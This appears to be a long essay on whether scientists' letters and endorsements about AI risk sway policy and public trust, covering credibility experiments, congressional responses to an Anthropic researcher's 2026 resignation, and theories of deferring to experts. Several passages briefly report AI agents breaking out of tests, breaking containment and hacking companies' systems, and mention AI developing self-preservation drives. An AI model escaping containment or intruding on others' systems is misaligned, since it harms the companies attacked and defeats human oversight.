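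| Containment letter, October 2026 | Hinton, Bengio and about 400 others | An international body to standardise containment and record every failure | A Canadian minister had already floated a similar body |

No leading company paused because of the first letter, and Musk started his own AI company that year. Members of the European Parliament who were negotiating the EU's AI Act replied that they shared some of the letter's concerns but found parts of it alarmist.

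The extinction statement has the best-documented official response. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, then called for a global AI panel modelled on the IPCC. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, responded within a day or so and announced the Bletchley Park summit about a week later. However, he had discussed "existential threats" from AI with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out, so the signatories did not give him the idea, though they may have given him a good moment to act.

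The demands became more precise over time. The heads of AI companies could sign the 2023 sentence and go on building AI, since it committed them to nothing specific. The signatories of the September 2026 letter set conditions that anyone can compare with a contract. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they asked companies to choose evaluators with no significant business ties to them, bring in several organisations with different expertise, let them publish, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as the company's own senior risk staff. More than 200 people eventually signed, according to *Governance*, a page by Transluce, the research group that founded and chairs the forum.

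### Does it matter who delivers the message?

Researchers have tested whether the source of a message affects readers by attributing the same text to different sources. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this with 2,142 American adults in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Participants read a short text about either the environmental benefits of AI or its energy costs, attributed to either an academic researcher or a news outlet, except for a control group, which read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from -100 to 100.

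The control group's average rating was 8.5. The positive text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from the news. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points respectively. The source made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes the team measured, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and that difference could easily be chance. The negative text also raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by about 5 points, from 42, and the source again made no significant difference.

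This is weaker evidence against scientific authority than it looks. The news outlets in the experiment were reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on the credibility of science. The experiment shows that readers didn't much care whether a scientist spoke directly or through a journalist.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested a different pair of sources on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant gave an opinion on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, then read a message in favour of it and gave their opinion again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the team told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing.

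In the experiment, reading a message written by an AI model raised support for a policy by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. Support rose about one point more among people who thought a human expert had written the message than among those who thought an AI had, a gap that chance could explain. People who thought an AI had written it changed their views by almost exactly as much as those who knew nothing about the author. About nine in ten people believed the label they saw, so the small gap was not due to readers ignoring the labels. The team designed the experiment to detect a gap of three points and could have missed a smaller one. It also chose policies on which few people had firm views and had the model include expert endorsements in the text, so even the unlabelled messages appealed to authority.

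Climate researchers have tested a message closer to an open letter, one that tells people how many scientists agree. In 2024, a team led by the psychologist Bojana Većkalov published an experiment on 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some participants read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. Others read this and also that 88 percent agree climate change is a crisis.

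The 97 percent message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, a substantial effect. It raised belief in climate change itself by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and worry by about 0.05, though the true effect on worry might be zero. It did not directly increase support for public action. Adding the word "crisis" made no difference. The effects were somewhat larger among people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned to the right, so the message did not polarise them.

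The AI letters would probably have less effect than this. A figure of 97 percent gives the share of a whole field that agrees, but readers of a letter with 400 names, like readers of the Oregon Petition, can't tell what share of the field those names represent.

None of these teams compared a Nobel laureate with an unknown scientist. They also showed the text to every participant. Outside an experiment, most people never see an open letter, so these studies cannot measure how much Hinton's name helps get one into the news.

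### Did the warnings make people care?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that the famous warnings did not even attract attention. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the two letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. In surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem.

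They also tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about extinction did worst in every demographic group. They say extinction did worst because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers remote from their own lives.

The team works for campaign and communications groups, which have an interest in finding out what messages work but also in selling a new approach. Its message test compared topics, not messengers, so it can't be used to judge whether Hinton would be more persuasive about jobs than a trade unionist. Searches are also a crude measure, because someone who reads about a letter in a newspaper has no need to search for it.

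But the public may already have agreed with the letters, without caring enough about the subject to act. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves report that around 60 percent of people were already worried about losing control of AI, a share that had held steady. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults shortly before it released the superintelligence statement, and 64 percent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none at all. The statement's signatories cannot have caused that majority, because the poll came first.

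In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher's resignation letter warning of extinction drew more than 100 million views on X within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). This is some evidence against the claim that such warnings cannot hold the public's interest, although a view may last a second and one person can account for several. Polls taken since then cannot show whether scientists' letters changed opinion. In the same few months people heard about the resignation, two letters from scientists and AI agents breaking into companies' systems, and a rise in worry could have come from any of these. To isolate a letter's effect, pollsters would have to randomise who saw it, or at least interview the same people before and after and ask who had heard of it.

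### What regulators do with written advice

Scientists who want to change a US federal rule can write to the agency in charge instead of the newspapers. Agencies must invite public comments on most proposed rules and consider them before issuing a final version. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the evidence each commenter cited.

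For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This goes against the fear that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material, at least in public comments. About half the research that commenters cited was in preprints, which journals had not yet reviewed, and a small group of organisations made over half of all self-citations.

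The team measured only what commenters supplied. It cites Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 for how agencies use comments. Love found that agencies made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment. Love argues that agencies cite comments, often ones they reject, to build a record that will stand up in court, which is close to Boswell's legitimizing use.

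The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret because a commenter who liked the draft would be happy to see it unchanged. The remaining third is also not a small share, although a change that accompanies a citation doesn't prove that the comment caused it. Tran and colleagues also cite research by Susan Yackee and others, who found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence.

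Whether famous signatories influence regulation depends on which comments regulators find useful. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents valued data and technical recommendations. Earlier researchers found that mass campaigns, in which many people send the same text, have little measurable influence on final rules. Tran and colleagues left such duplicates out of their analysis, along with more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages. They would also have excluded the one-sentence extinction statement. A laureate would probably achieve more by sending a regulator a tested method for measuring a model's abilities than by signing a statement, but none of these researchers compared eminent commenters with obscure ones.

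### Congress and the Anthropic researchers

Jacob Coxon had won no prizes and was little known to the public. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had left Anthropic, and warned that AI developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had worked there for four months and gave up his equity. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another current employee, wrote that extinction could come within a few years.

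Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action that week, most of them Democrats. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. On this evidence, Coxon had a more visible effect on what officials discussed than any of the letters had.

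Congressional leaders were calmer. The House had four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned only a vote on data centres. President Trump had no concerns about extinction, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill that they might introduce within a week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Gold's sources attributed this largely to Coxon's resignation, LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But Thune had already told Reuters in July that a bill would address "catastrophic risks", according to *US lawmakers call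 for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (Geo News, 2026). Six House members had proposed mandatory security audits the same month. Coxon may therefore have sped up work that the senators had already begun.

Lawmakers did not hurry for long. By 15 September Congress had bills from Sanders, Josh Hawley and John Kennedy but no timetable for a vote on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Two weeks later the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On the same day Johnson stood beside AI executives at the White House and offered "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

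Discussion continued, and by early December members had put forward three serious proposals for a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One was still a discussion draft, and none had become law.

### Did inside knowledge count for more than fame?

Coxon's inside knowledge cannot be the whole explanation for the response in Congress. Hinton had just left Google when he began warning about AI in 2023, and his warnings did not cause a comparable response. The News International points out that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who both left senior posts at OpenAI, had also raised the alarm before Coxon. They had inside knowledge too, and more standing than he did.

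Coxon had some advantages they lacked. His colleagues publicly confirmed his account while still working for Anthropic. He had given up money to speak, which is some evidence of honesty. Above all, he spoke after a summer in which AI agents broke out of tests and hacked other companies' systems. Members of Congress who would have dismissed a warning in 2023 had now read about real incidents. Anthropic's name probably helped too, since headlines called him an Anthropic researcher more often than they explained his work.

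Coxon was also well placed to make his claim, because he was reporting what people in the laboratories believe, and a colleague can know that better than any outside scientist. His post is good evidence that many people building AI are frightened, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Hubinger's figure of 10 percent was a personal estimate with no published calculation behind it. A legislator could reasonably conclude from the post that the companies need outside inspection, without accepting the prediction.

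Insiders aren't always well received either. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October people close to the White House and Congress were calling the current AI leaders a political liability. Those leaders know as much about their own models as Coxon did, but they have far more to gain from the rules Congress writes.

### What the dates cannot show

On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, Newsom signed a law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The post can't have helped the bill pass, because the California legislature had finished its session in August.

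The October letter could also be wrongly credited with influencing policy. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and collect reports of incidents, which is close to what the 400 scientists requested. He proposed it in an article dated 30 September, two weeks before the scientists published their letter, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026). The scientists may have been talking to his officials beforehand, or both may have been reacting to the same events. David Lie, a Toronto professor who signed, said that the scientists wrote the letter because models were breaking containment during tests. If those incidents also worried ministers, the letter and the policy would appear at about the same time even if no minister read the letter.

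Dates can rule out an event that came too late to have caused a policy, but they are weaker evidence that an earlier event did cause it. A slow response doesn't prove that a statement failed. Sanders and Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence eleven months after Hinton and Bengio asked for one. They might have taken the idea from the statement, from Coxon or from neither.

The September letter is the easiest to check because its demands are specific. Its signatories began by welcoming AI companies' calls for embedded evaluators, so the companies had moved first. On 12 September, six days before the letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same access as employees, in response to a similar pledge from Anthropic. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September. *OpenAI Somewhat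 Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, it credited the accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

The agreements match some of the letter's conditions. OpenAI chose four organisations with different specialities, and one of them, Apollo Research, will publish two reports that OpenAI cannot censor merely because a finding is unfavourable. But the assessors get only "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, and Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Even the terms that match are poor evidence of the letter's influence, because evaluators were already using a standard with similar aims, published by the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and would probably have asked for such terms anyway.

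The evaluators also had a stake in the outcome. Transluce, which chairs the forum, is one of OpenAI's four assessors, and its chief executive signed the letter. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of the forum's members have close ties to the industry and to the same charitable funders. Hinton's signature may have reassured readers who would otherwise have discounted the evaluators' request for more access, but OpenAI and the White House were already discussing an agreement and did not need his name to reach it.

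On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the accord. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the six companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the commitment is voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments that Stan lists includes the letter's conditions on independence, publication or access.

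## Does endorsing a policy cost a scientist credibility?

Scientists who sign a letter may lose credibility even if the letter changes no law. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council warned the leaders of the UN's climate panel that advocacy could only hurt the panel's credibility, and many scientists fear the same for themselves. The public might decide that an endorser is biased, and so might fellow scientists, who also have a say over jobs, grants and invitations to speak.

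### Experiments on invented scientists

In the summer of 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University in Virginia showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Each participant read one of six versions of the post, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. In the mildest, Wilson reported a recent finding. In others he discussed several policies, called for action in general, or backed a particular policy.

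Dr Wilson was as credible when he called for limits on carbon emissions from coal plants as when he only reported evidence. His rating fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and then only slightly. Participants' opinion of the scientific community did not fall. But the test was a mild one, as one of the researchers concedes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* Participants saw only a post promoting an interview, and Dr Wilson was an older white man, whom people may judge less harshly than other scientists. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to treat them as "a green light", according to the publisher's release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

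Dr Wilson also appeared in a larger experiment the next year, which Beall and colleagues ran with 2,453 Americans. Participants read an extract from his newspaper article on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some read only about the dangers, while others also read his call for either a mild law or a divisive one. When he called for compulsory yearly flu shots, his credibility fell by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. No other proposal lowered it significantly, and some raised it: limits on coastal building by 0.26 points, severe weather alerts by 0.28 and tax rebates for solar panels by 0.29.

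Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, invented a different scientist, Dr Riley Spence, to test whether it helps scientists to be open about their values. They ran two online experiments about bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics whose safety scientists dispute, with 494 and 482 Americans. In one, Dr Spence judged whether the chemical was harmful. In the other, he recommended stricter or looser regulation. Some participants learned that he put economic growth first, others that he put public health first, and the rest nothing about his values.

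Disclosing a value never raised trust in the scientist, even among people who shared it. Saying he put economic growth first lowered trust by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale when he was judging the evidence and by 1.05 when he was recommending a policy. Saying he put public health first lowered trust by 0.46 points in the experiment on evidence and made no significant difference in the one on policy. Participants were suspicious when his conclusion matched his stated value. For instance, those who cared most about public health trusted him 0.92 points less if he said he shared that priority and then found the chemical harmful. When his conclusion went against his stated value, trust usually did not fall.

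Both samples were younger and more liberal than the country, and the team calls the results exploratory. If the results hold, advisers who are open may lose trust by it. Elliott and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that researchers lose trust when they disclose industry funding. Fei-Fei Li might therefore have lost some readers' trust by mentioning her company in her article against SB 1047, although I expect readers who learned of it from a critic would have trusted her even less.

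Scientists who warn the public often show their feelings. In *Narratives of hope and concern?*, Van Eck and van der Meer (2025) had 882 Americans read a blog post about the climate by a fictional "Professor Wilson". Readers rated his credibility at 5.02 out of 7 when he was hopeful, 5.01 when he was frightened and 4.86 when he was neutral, and chance could explain the differences. It also made no overall difference whether he described his own family's experience of a heatwave or gave statistics. He scored lowest, at 4.70, when he told the family story without emotion, compared with 5.18 when he told it hopefully. The frightened version moved readers more, but it did not make them see climate change as a greater risk or make them more willing to act. Professor Wilson endorsed no policy, so the experiment shows only that a scientist can sound afraid without losing credibility.

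### Why the policy seems to matter more than the advocacy

Dr Wilson lost more credibility by supporting nuclear power than by opposing coal emissions, so taking sides does not by itself explain the loss. Controversy alone does not explain it either. Beall's participants rated the divisive climate proposal almost as controversial as compulsory flu shots (3.51 against 3.64 out of 5), but only endorsing the flu shots reduced the scientist's credibility.

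Beall and colleagues suggest that a compulsory injection affects everyone personally, whereas few people own land on the coast. Participants' answers about motives are consistent with this. Those who read the flu shot proposal were less likely to think that Dr Wilson wanted to serve the public, and more likely to attribute his article to his politics. On all four topics, participants who believed he wanted to serve the public found him more credible. Those who thought he was trying to persuade them did not find him less credible, and on flu and climate they found him slightly more credible.

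Whether the audience agrees with the scientist probably matters too. In Elliott's experiments, participants trusted Dr Spence 1.33 points more when he found the chemical harmful than when he found it safe, and 1.46 points more when he wanted stricter regulation. Both gaps are larger than the average effect of any disclosure about his values. Participants may have taken a warning as a sign of good intentions, or they may have already distrusted the chemical.

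This evidence is indirect. Beall and colleagues found that political ideology did not explain their results. But ideology is a poor guide to someone's opinion of flu shots, so agreement with the particular policy could still have affected the results.

For AI, this would mean that endorsing a popular safety law does little harm to a scientist's credibility with the public. SB 1047 was popular with voters, so Hinton probably risked less by supporting it than Li did by opposing it. A scientist who called for something that interfered with people's own lives, such as banning a chatbot they use every day, might lose more credibility, as Dr Wilson did over flu shots.

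### When *Nature* backed a candidate

The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. Endorsing a candidate differs from endorsing a policy, and a journal has a reputation of its own. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how the endorsement affected trust. In the summer of 2021, he showed half of a sample of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement and the other half a notice about the journal's new design. He compared the two groups separately among people who preferred Trump and people who preferred Biden.

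| What Zhang measured | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | Down 0.85 standard deviations | Up 0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | Down 0.63 | No significant change |
| Share who asked for *Nature*'s article on vaccines and new variants | Down 14 points, from 37 percent | No significant change, from 56 percent |
| Trust that American scientists are well informed | Down 0.13 | No significant change |
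| Trust that American scientists are unbiased | Down 0.16 | No significant change |

Trump supporters lost a great deal of trust in *Nature* over one short message, about three times as much as Dr Wilson lost over flu shots when both losses are put on the same scale. The message also made them less likely to ask for vaccine information during a wave of infections. The journal gained almost nothing in return, as Zhang found little evidence that the message changed anyone's view of either candidate.

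Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. That suggests they learned something new about the journal and were not just reacting to Biden's name. An institution that people believe to be neutral therefore has the most trust to lose. This somewhat supports Bengio's refusal to let the UN panel make recommendations, though recommending audits is much milder than endorsing a presidential candidate.

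Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed Zhang's data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*. They confirmed the damage to the journal but found weaker evidence of damage to scientists in general. Zhang notes that he measured opinions only once, right after the message, so the effect may have faded. Outside the experiment, most people probably never saw the endorsement.

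### How much the public trusts scientists

Americans' trust in scientists fell during the pandemic but has been roughly steady since. If endorsements were badly damaging that trust, it should still be falling as more scientists take sides. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 percent in 2020 to 73 percent in 2023. It was 77 percent in October 2025, about the same as a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew Research Center also reports a wide gap between the parties, with 90 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans confident, but scientists still rank above business leaders and elected officials.

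The size of the decline depends on the starting point. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in medical scientists fell from 43 percent in April 2020 to 29 percent in October 2025, but it was only 24 percent in 2016. Verasight's *How much trust people place in science and scientists* (2026) found in May that 68 percent trusted science and scientists. That isn't evidence of a further fall, because Verasight worded its question differently and offered a neutral answer, which 19 percent chose.

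None of these surveys can show whether endorsements played any part, and Americans lost confidence in other civic institutions at the same time. Americans also seem to distinguish scientists from the officials above them. In February 2026 they had more confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026). Trust in the agencies had dropped from about 75 percent in 2024 to between 60 and 62 percent, according to a summary by the Partnership to End Addiction (2026). Accepting a post at the top of such an agency may affect a scientist's credibility more than signing a letter.

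AI scientists start with a less favorable public image than other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national samples of Americans to rate scientists from 1 to 5 on thirteen measures. The table shows five of them, and a higher score is better on each.

| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
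|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unbiased in their own field | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

The public thinks AI scientists are nearly as competent as other scientists but much less trustworthy. Prizes therefore help an AI scientist least with trustworthiness, which the public doubts most. Acting against one's own interest, as Jacob Coxon did when he gave up his equity, may help more. Beall and colleagues describe it as well established that people trust a speaker more when they believe the speaker is acting against their own interest.

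So far, party affects ratings of AI scientists less than ratings of other scientists. In 2025, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with gaps of 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. The lead author, Dror Walter, said that year in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet". But most members of Congress who demanded action after Coxon's resignation in 2026 were Democrats. If AI safety becomes one party's cause, Zhang's results would be a better guide than Kotcher's to how much credibility scientists lose by endorsing a policy.

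### What colleagues think

Many scientists fear their colleagues' judgment more than the public's. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, report 2018 interviews with 47 climate experts in Britain and the United States. Some thought that advocates lose objectivity, or at least appear to. Others objected to scientists speaking outside their field, because lay people can't tell where the expertise stops. One recalled a senior researcher publicly accusing him and his friends, without naming them, of seeking fame and not knowing what they were talking about.

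Several interviewees said that declaring they spoke only as citizens did not help, because audiences still treated them as experts. Others saw a risk in simply "explaining the science". A scientist briefs officials, sees no change in policy, assumes they have not understood and explains again. But the officials may have understood and weighed the matter differently. Some interviewees had also found that colleagues took their silence as support for the other side.

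The risk falls mainly on younger scientists. Many of the younger climate experts interviewed by Messling and her co-authors wanted to speak out more but planned to wait until they had made their names. Hinton and Bengio have no such reason to wait. Eminence therefore affects who endorses policies as well as whose endorsements get noticed, and the public hears disproportionately from people whose careers can survive a dispute. Because the study recruited partly through personal recommendations and covered only climate experts, its interviews can't establish how common these fears are or whether AI researchers share them.

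Scientists also judge advocacy by whether they share its aims. Gregory, Bridle and Wilson (2024), in *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges*, ask why people accept doctors who campaign for public health but accuse conservation biologists of overstepping their role. Two of the three work for a bird conservation charity, so they have an interest in the answer, but their comparison is good and fits the results of the experiments on the public.

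AI researchers are far from sharing an aim. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects named experts' guesses at the probability of an AI catastrophe. They range from zero for LeCun to about 50 percent for Hinton and almost 100 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. The figures come from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI, and nobody has a way to check them.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can always switch off, and thought others overstated the danger. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Even so, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent thought such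 risks were overstated, so some evidently held both opinions.

The least worried respondents also knew least about research on AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that better explanation might change minds, but people who already worry about a danger are more likely to read about it, so the worry could have come first. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme he belonged to.

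Field did not ask respondents what they thought of Hinton or LeCun, but his two clusters suggest how colleagues would see an endorsement. Researchers who think of AI as a tool can dismiss Hinton for straying into speculation, while those who expect AI to act on its own can dismiss LeCun for not having read the arguments. Either judgment may be unfair. In Canada, the complaints that Hinton and Bengio spread gloom came from people in the AI world, not from a public that had stopped believing them.

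### Hinton and the radiologists

A forecast is easier for colleagues and the public to judge than an opinion. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

Hinton was well placed to judge how fast software would learn to read scans, and it did improve quickly. American regulators have since cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. But how many radiologists hospitals need also depends on how hospitals work. Radiologists carry out procedures, advise other doctors and talk to patients as well as reading scans, and demand for scans kept rising. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed over 50 percent more radiologists than when Hinton said people should stop training them. Training a radiologist takes years, so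 medical schools that had followed his advice would have left hospitals short.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This explanation is only half convincing, because his remark was advice about training people, which doesn't follow from a claim about images alone, and because a forecast with no date is hard to prove wrong. The next year he conceded plainly to Canada's senators that the forecast had failed.

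Geoffrey Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists has done him little visible harm. Its five-year deadline had passed by the time he won the Nobel Prize in 2024, and senators still treated him as an authority. The Nobel committee was rewarding his early work, which the forecast does not affect. The mistake is more relevant to his predictions of mass unemployment, because he is again inferring what employers will do from what a machine can do. It is less relevant to his warning that people could lose control of AI, which rests more on how the systems work, but it is still a reason to be wary of any date he gives.

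### What nobody has tested

Hardly any experiment has put a real AI scientist's name on a real AI policy, so we can only guess at the effect on the credibility of Hinton, Bengio or Li from experiments that used invented scientists, such as Dr Wilson and Dr Spence, and other subjects. Unlike an invented scientist, Hinton has a failed forecast, a Nobel Prize and a long record of interviews, and people who know of him will judge his next endorsement with these in mind. Many people would know nothing about him, since Americans generally can't name any living scientist, according to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*.

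Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could describe SB 53 to a large sample, attribute the same endorsement to Hinton, Li, an unnamed professor or nobody, and ask separately how competent and how honest the endorser seemed. Some participants should also read a reply from an eminent opponent, because real endorsements usually draw one and Beall's participants never saw one. Participants would need to answer again some weeks later. The test should include AI researchers too, since Zhang, Kotcher, Elliott and their colleagues all asked the general public, and the scientists Messling interviewed worried more about what their peers would think.

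## When does an endorsement help public reasoning, and when does it replace it?

Experiments can show whom people trust, but not whether that trust is deserved. Didier Raoult, for example, was trusted enough to interest two presidents in a drug that did not work.

A citizen who learns that a Nobel laureate backs a bill can defer, accepting the conclusion because of who holds it. She can also treat the laureate's view as a contribution to deliberation, the public reasoning in which people defend, challenge and revise a policy. Li's and Bengio's articles on SB 1047 gave Californians arguments to weigh, whereas the release announcing the veto gave only three names. But nobody can deliberate about everything, so philosophers have asked how much deference a democracy can allow, and on what terms.

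### Citizens choose the aims, experts judge the means

Nobody has time to check the evidence behind every vaccine, bridge and AI model, and even scientists rely on specialists in neighbouring fields. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks a democracy can handle this dependence by dividing the work. In his proposal, as *The Division of epistemic labor in democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) describes it, citizens choose society's aims and judge whether their politicians have pursued them, while experts and politicians work out the means. Californian voters, for example, could decide how much growth they would give up to make a disaster less likely, and computer scientists could estimate how much a testing rule would reduce the risk.

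Christiano opposes giving experts extra votes. People will never agree on a ranking of moral competence, and he thinks everyone else would see a scheme that favoured the well educated as a way of serving that group's interests.

The difficulty is that experts may pursue their own aims, and citizens cannot easily catch them. Christiano relies on four mechanisms to keep them honest:

- Solidarity. Citizens rely on experts who share their political and moral aims, as a union member might rely on the union's economist.
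- Overlapping understanding. People who know part of an expert's field can check part of the work. A statistician who has never trained an AI model can still see that a test used too few examples.
- Competition. Experts attached to rival parties look for the evidence that their opponents left out.
- Sanctions. Experts whom others catch being careless or dishonest lose posts, support or reputation.

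Sanctions such as public criticism can work but still come too late, as Elisabeth Bik's criticism of Raoult's study did. They are probably weakest against the most eminent scientists, since Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists did him very little harm.

Prijić-Samaržija accepts most of the proposal but worries that citizens could live under these mechanisms without knowing whether they work, and so would still be trusting blindly. She wants people to have evidence for their trust, such as an institution's reputation or proof that rivals have checked a claim. An expert's authority would then come from the citizen's own reasons for relying on it. Christiano partly meets this reasonable demand, since he says that politicians who follow a theory they can't assess do have a reason to follow it, which is that other experts think well of it.

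It is less clear how much should be left to specialists. According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a political philosophy blog, Christiano would have people vote on values and not on policies. A Californian who cared about safety could then have voted for that value, but not on whether SB 53 should include audits.

### How to choose between Hinton and LeCun

Telling citizens to rely on experts is little help when the experts contradict each other. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson could use in that situation: the arguments each side gives, the number of other experts who agree with each side, appraisals by other experts (including degrees and prizes), the competing experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

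Arguments are useful even to someone who cannot follow all of them. Goldman separates "esoteric" statements, which only experts can check, from "exoteric" ones, which anybody can. Whether an AI system might develop goals of its own is an esoteric question, but anyone could read SB 1047's kill-switch clause to see if it covered models on someone else's computer, so that question was close to exoteric. A layperson can also notice when one expert rebuts every objection and the other never does, which is some evidence of who knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quick, polished answers, since lawyers can coach a witness to give them.

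How much an additional endorsement supports a claim depends partly on whether the endorser judged it independently. Goldman measures the value of an expert's opinion by dividing the chance that she would hold it if it were true by the chance that she would hold it if it were false. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Hinton would believe a true claim about AI 80 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent of the time. His ratio is 4, so someone who thought the claim as likely true as false should now put the odds at 4 to 1. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. A disciple who would repeat Hinton's opinion whether it was right or wrong has a ratio of 1, so the odds would stay at 4 to 1 however many such disciples agreed with him.

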